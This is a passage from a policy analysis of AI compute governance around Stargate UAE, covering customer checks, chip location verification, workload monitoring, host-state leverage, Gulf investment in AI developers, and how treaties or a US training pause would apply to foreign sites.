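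A general KYC duty would apply to all customers, including Emirati, British and American ones, while the November rule requires checks mainly to find customers from restricted countries. The United States has considered such a duty. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

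Ansari considers know-your-customer (KYC) checks feasible in the near term and says the main difficulty is coordination between providers. A customer that one provider turns away can divide its work among several others, possibly in different countries. To detect this, providers or governments would have to share records across borders, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work best when the provider is independent of the customer. Under the 2025 plan for Stargate UAE, OpenAI is both the first customer and a joint operator. It would learn little from checking its own identity. To check OpenAI's account of its own computing, a regulator would need records from Oracle or G42, or an outside auditor.

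### Verifying where a chip is

Smuggling is the main reason to verify where chips are. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, over seven times the capacity of the planned first phase in Abu Dhabi. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

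That ratio does not measure smuggling directly. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so legal trade through Malaysia also widens the gap. The figures also include ordinary servers. The authors infer that many of the goods are AI servers because units on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average. This is good evidence of a large flow of AI hardware, but it cannot show which shipments were illegal.

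A location check based on signal delay works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret cryptographic key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The chip can be no farther from the server than the signal could travel in half that time.

If a server in Abu Dhabi receives a valid reply from a chip 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 km away, because light travels about 1,200 km in that time and the signal has to make a round trip. The limit falls to 400 km if the signal went through ordinary optical fiber, where light is about a third slower. A chip in Hong Kong, about 6,000 km away, could not reply in less than 40 milliseconds.

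The check can therefore rule out distant countries but is poor at identifying a building. A circle of 600 km around Abu Dhabi includes parts of Iran, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area, but network congestion and indirect cable routes slow the replies, which loosens the limit on the chip's distance. Someone trying to deceive the system can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves little about its location.

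This evidence is reliable only if the secret key that identifies the chip stays secret. If a smuggler extracted the key, a machine in Abu Dhabi could respond to checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Nvidia's recent data center chips carry unique keys in their hardware, which makes such theft difficult, though flaws in the chip's firmware or a physical attack could expose the keys.

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by comparing serial numbers in the building with export records. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the 70,000 chips in a full first phase were missing, inspectors checking 300 random positions would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. But the host state has to admit the inspectors, and the operator must not be able to choose the sample or move chips during the visit.

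In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it as an optional service for customers that want to monitor their own equipment, starting with Blackwell chips. An honest operator in Abu Dhabi could use it to reassure Washington, but it wouldn't help locate smuggled chips because smugglers wouldn't install it.

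As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have made the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips within six months of enactment. Exporters would also have had to report evidence of diversion or tampering. Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes in the November 2026 rule includes no comparable requirement.

### Finding out what the chips compute

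Even a perfect location system would not show whether a training run was safe. OpenAI could train a model in Abu Dhabi with every chip in the right building and every user on the approved list. The location data would not show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether OpenAI had skipped important tests.

With workload reporting, a regulator would at least know that a large run was under way. A useful report would include the developer's name, the number of chips, the start date and the expected number of operations. At 40% of peak speed, 70,000 B200s could pass 10^26 operations in about 18 days. A regulator that learned of the run only when the developer released the model would have missed the chance to ask for tests during training or for better protection of the weights.

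The provider's records could be used to check such a report. The number of chip-hours a customer used sets an upper limit on how many operations it could have performed. But chip-hours do not distinguish training from inference, because a busy chatbot can keep the same chips fully occupied.

Software can distinguish AI training from other workloads to some extent. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. Those results come from cooperative conditions, where customers weren't trying to hide training. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised training runs, and their accuracy falls when a customer spreads a run across providers.

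A classifier with 95% accuracy could also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 jobs at a data center are large training runs, and the classifier is right about 95% of those runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. An alarm this unreliable might justify asking the customer a question, but not shutting down a service.

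Power monitoring is cheaper but less specific. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, and would be too small to detect in the site's total electricity use. A much larger run would show up as a sustained load, but so might a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

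The most direct approach is to have the chip count its own operations. The H100 already contains performance counters, but its makers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile operator because firmware can access them. One alternative is to place thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which would stop work when a licensed allowance ran out. Ten thousand of these circuits, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another is a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, which would monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. It would be easier to protect but would create a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.

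Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these designs, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Even if the companies began in December 2026, the chips would not be widespread enough until mid-2032 at the earliest. For the chips now going into Abu Dhabi and Narvik, regulators will have to rely on company records, power data and inspections.

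## What host governments gain, and the effect on races and agreements

A government that hosts a large AI cluster gains leverage, meaning it can harm the other side by withholding something. The home state has leverage too. At Stargate UAE, the two sides could withhold the following.

| Who holds it | What it can withhold | Who bears the cost | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Electricity | Operators, tenants and the Emirati owner | Within hours |
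| Host | Physical access | American staff and any inspectors | At once |
| Host | Permits | Companies planning later phases | Over months |
| Host | Capital | AI developers that need money | At the next funding round |
| Home | New chips, through licenses | The owner and its tenants | From the next shipment, and more each year |
| Home | Software support | Whoever runs the chips | Gradually, as faults and security flaws go unrepaired |

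Most of these measures also hurt the side that uses them. If the UAE cut the power to Stargate UAE, OpenAI would lose computing capacity, but G42's consortium would be left with an idle $30 billion project. A host that builds large amounts of power generation for AI also needs its tenants to stay. At full capacity, the planned campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

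### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how such bargains change over time. Before a foreign company opens a mine, the host government needs its money and skills, so it offers good terms. Once the company has invested, it cannot move the mine, so the government can demand higher taxes or a share of ownership. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

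Stargate UAE differs from Vernon's mine because an Emirati company leads the consortium that owns the project, so much of any stranded capital would be the host's own. OpenAI is a customer and can leave more easily than an owner could, as it showed in Norway and Britain.

Chips also lose their value much faster than a mine does. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of the H100, which came out two years earlier. If that pace continued, a cluster in Abu Dhabi whose operator could not buy new chips would have about a fifth of a rival site's computing power after four years, assuming the two started out equal and the rival replaced its chips one for one every two years.

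Rapid replacement therefore reverses Vernon's bargain, but only over several years. In a crisis lasting weeks, the chips already installed matter more than new shipments. If the Emirati government seized a full first phase and had the engineers to use it, a ban on new shipments would come too late to prevent a large training run, which could take less than three weeks.

### What Washington got from licensing

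American leverage was strongest while G42 was still waiting for chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sent researchers to the UAE in late 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a strategy of offering chips with conditions attached. Under American pressure, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, from its data centers. A G42 representative said the scrapped Chinese hardware was worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already depreciated. In late 2024 the US government reportedly approved H100 chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE.

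The researchers doubted that the break with China was complete. G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, a fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei, and as of 2021 e& owned 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE. American pressure had clearly changed what was inside G42's buildings but had done less to change the country's wider ties with China.

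Under the May 2025 deal, the UAE would match every dollar it put into the Abu Dhabi campus with a dollar for AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). A source told Axios the total could reach $20 billion. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, The Straits Times reported.

Deliveries were still slow. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department still had to approve every sale, and it reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. In November 2025 the department authorized 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The figure appears to be per company, since Just Security calculates that the chips would fill a 100 MW data center in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, but by July 2026 it had received only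 a "first batch" of unknown size.

### Why Washington upgraded the UAE

The July 2026 rule gave up much of this leverage by letting approved companies receive chips without a license. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave military and economic reasons. The department said the UAE had worked with the United States for decades against Iran and its allies, and had "played a key role" in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. It also called the UAE the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East and put Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

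Just Security argued that the administration had asked for too little in return. It found no new security commitments and no visible concession on Emirati relations with China or Russia. The one reported promise was that G42 would become an American company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which would give Washington more oversight.

They also pointed to the president's family. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East. Just Security suggested that these ties may have helped the UAE in July. The timing does not prove that the stake led to the approvals, and for months after the purchase G42 still received far fewer chips than it wanted. But the president's relatives had a financial connection to the man who stood to gain most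 from the decision, which makes the official reasons harder to take at face value.

The wartime alliance is probably enough to explain the timing. The UAE had become more useful to Washington, and Emirati leaders were openly frustrated about the chips. Washington kept some strong leverage, because G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

### Gulf money for OpenAI

The UAE's investment funds give it leverage over American developers that doesn't depend on where the chips are. MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor, closed a $49 billion AI fund in July 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), MGX had already co-led a $122 billion funding round at OpenAI and a $30 billion round at its rival Anthropic that year. It had also invested in xAI.

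In October OpenAI was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock about a $30 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 6 TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that OpenAI had cut its target by at least a third and that a group of Emirati investors, including MGX, would probably be the largest contributor. A day later, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised a first installment of $11 billion, with MGX and SoftBank taking part, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion rather than the $1.5 trillion it had originally sought.

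Even the whole $11 billion would buy less than 1% of OpenAI at that price, so MGX's share of this round cannot give it control. Its influence comes from OpenAI's need for the next installment, which is greater when other investors are cautious. But refusing would also hurt MGX, because a failed round would reduce the value of the OpenAI shares it already holds.

The Emirati state is also becoming a larger customer of OpenAI. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi at the start of November, on matters ranging from government permits to the investments of the state fund Mubadala. OpenAI could therefore lose both an investor and a client in a dispute over access to the Stargate site, which gives it a reason to argue the UAE's case in Washington.

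### Iran's attacks and the new campus plan

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran warned in its April video that Stargate UAE was also a potential target. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Emirati officials responded by reconsidering the whole 5 GW campus, planned as a single site of 10 square miles. They were considering spreading the later phases across the country, constructing buildings underground, installing interceptors for drones and missiles, and using blast-resistant concrete, according to people cited in the Reuters report in The Straits Times. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and the project's details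 were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

The war has made the UAE more dependent on American protection, which gives Washington more leverage. But the new layout would make outside oversight harder, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and satellite images would show less of an underground cluster. If a hardened site held both AI chips and military data, the government would have a strong reason to refuse inspectors entry.

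### Do foreign sites help in a race with China?

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the United States is in a race with China and that sites such as Stargate UAE help it win. Their argument has two main premises.

One argument for exporting American chips is that partners will otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Axios that the company wanted to bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails". In early 2025, CSIS found that China could not match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale. The UAE's threat to switch was therefore weak at the time, which suggests that Washington could have held out for stricter terms. The threat will be stronger if Chinese chips improve. Gulf investors also have options outside both countries. MGX, for example, has put more money into a data center near Paris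 built around the French AI company Mistral.

Supporters also assume that foreign sites add capacity that the United States could not build as quickly at home. Just Security cites a model, published by two of its authors, in which connecting a 100 MW data center took an average of about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with about 24 months in the United States. The wartime scenario includes an assumed delay of six months, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual insurance costing 0.5% of the investment. The delay lengthens the UAE time to 28 months, four months longer than the American one, and under these assumptions the return on investment probably falls below the American level. Nobody has yet published a measured wartime average for the connection time.

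Even a site that is built quickly adds to total computing power only if there are chips to fill it. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sent to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to Texas or another site. Gulf investment would then at first change only where computing happens, and would increase the total later by financing more chip production.

In the short run, a shortage of chips would limit the world's total computing power wherever the data centers stood, which weakens the criticism that sites abroad speed up a dangerous build-out. But the critics are right that Gulf money adds to the race. Under the matching clause in the 2025 deal, that money pays for American data centers as well as Emirati ones. MGX also finances several competing developers at once, which lets all of them spend more than they otherwise could.

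Critics also predicted that an upgrade for the UAE would lead its neighbors to demand the same, and Just Security named Saudi Arabia and Israel in July. On December 1, The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reported that Nvidia and its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel alone by 2030. The combined total for Israel and Qatar, up to 500,000 chips, is about seven times the number estimated for the first phase of Stargate UAE. Israel and Qatar may not have won the license-free treatment that the UAE has, but large sales have spread beyond one favored partner. The three countries were deepening their cooperation on AI with Washington in November, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

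The last criticism, that Gulf sites give Chinese companies access to chips they could not otherwise use, has been much weaker since the November 2026 remote-access rule. Washington has also approved some direct sales, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). A Chinese developer gains most from renting chips in Abu Dhabi when they are much better than the ones it can buy. The remaining danger is evasion, and each additional host gives BIS more customers to check.

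The case for the sites is weaker than it was before the war. The sites still tie partners to American suppliers, but the claim that the Gulf can build faster no longer has good support.

### What a treaty would ask of a host state

Some researchers want governments to slow the race by agreeing on limits to AI training and checking that everyone keeps to them. Three proposals show how much such an agreement would need from a country like the UAE.

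The strictest proposal is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require members to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. One server with eight B200s would exceed that threshold. The first phase in Abu Dhabi could pass the training limit in about four and a half hours, so inspectors would need to monitor what the chips were doing almost continuously. The UAE would have to declare its sites, admit the inspectors and ban larger runs by law, but it could keep running existing models.

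Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to verify limits on training without inspecting every chip. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of how they trained each model. Inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the records. A host government would have to give inspectors access to the chips and help them track who owned each one.

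In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries that regulate AI to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones and would restrict chip exports to them. Under this system, the UAE would need its own laws and a competent regulator, and it could lose its chip supply without certification.

Foreign sites make all three harder to negotiate. Washington and Beijing could agree between themselves to inspect chips on their own territory, but inspecting chips in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Narvik also requires the host government's consent, and the host can ask for something in return. A host that refused could also attract developers who want to train outside the limits.

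The counterargument is that hosting gives more countries a reason to support an agreement. A state with no advanced chips has little to lose if a treaty fails and may see a limit on training as a way for the leaders to stay ahead. A host has an industry to protect and can demand a say in the rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, since states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

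Whether the UAE would accept such an exchange depends on what it wants from AI. Its strategists told CSIS researchers that they hoped to get 20% of non-oil GDP from AI by 2031. Running existing models could achieve much of that goal, and most recent Gulf deals are about applying AI, according to Just Security. But a foreign official told the researchers that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to soon do any human job and to transform national security. If he does, he may be unwilling to leave the most powerful models to others.

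For now, host governments' ability to block agreements probably matters more than their ability to help shape them. Al-Monitor's *Gulf tech ambitions face Trump-Xi test* (2026) observed before talks on AI competition in September that hosts have a strong interest in what the United States and China decide, but no agreement yet gives them a formal role. The United States could still press hosts to join an agreement by making future chip shipments conditional on inspections. This works only if it keeps its power to refuse shipments, which it has partly given up in the UAE.

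### Would a pause ordered in Washington reach Abu Dhabi?

If Congress ordered American companies to stop training models above a certain size, the order could bind OpenAI and Oracle in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas, because both are American. OpenAI would have to stop any such run on G42's chips, even if its contract obliged it to keep paying for them.

The order would not automatically bind the Emirati company G42. If G42 used the idle chips to train its own model, Washington would have to act indirectly. It could end G42's approval, refuse new licenses, tell Nvidia to stop supporting the machines and forbid American engineers to help. None of these steps would switch off the chips already installed. Losing American engineers might hurt G42 most in the short run, because it has less technical talent than the large American cloud companies. One workforce report found that only about 15% of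 AI specialists in the UAE had been educated there.

The result would be different if G42 had become an American company by then. If it were incorporated in the United States, the pause would apply to it directly, although its machines would still be in the UAE and the Emirati government could order its local staff to keep them running. If only its shareholders were American, the pause would apply to it only if Congress wrote the law to cover American-owned foreign companies. Whether a pause applied to the owner of the largest foreign Stargate site or only to its tenants could therefore depend on the meaning of "become U.S. companies", which BIS left undefined.
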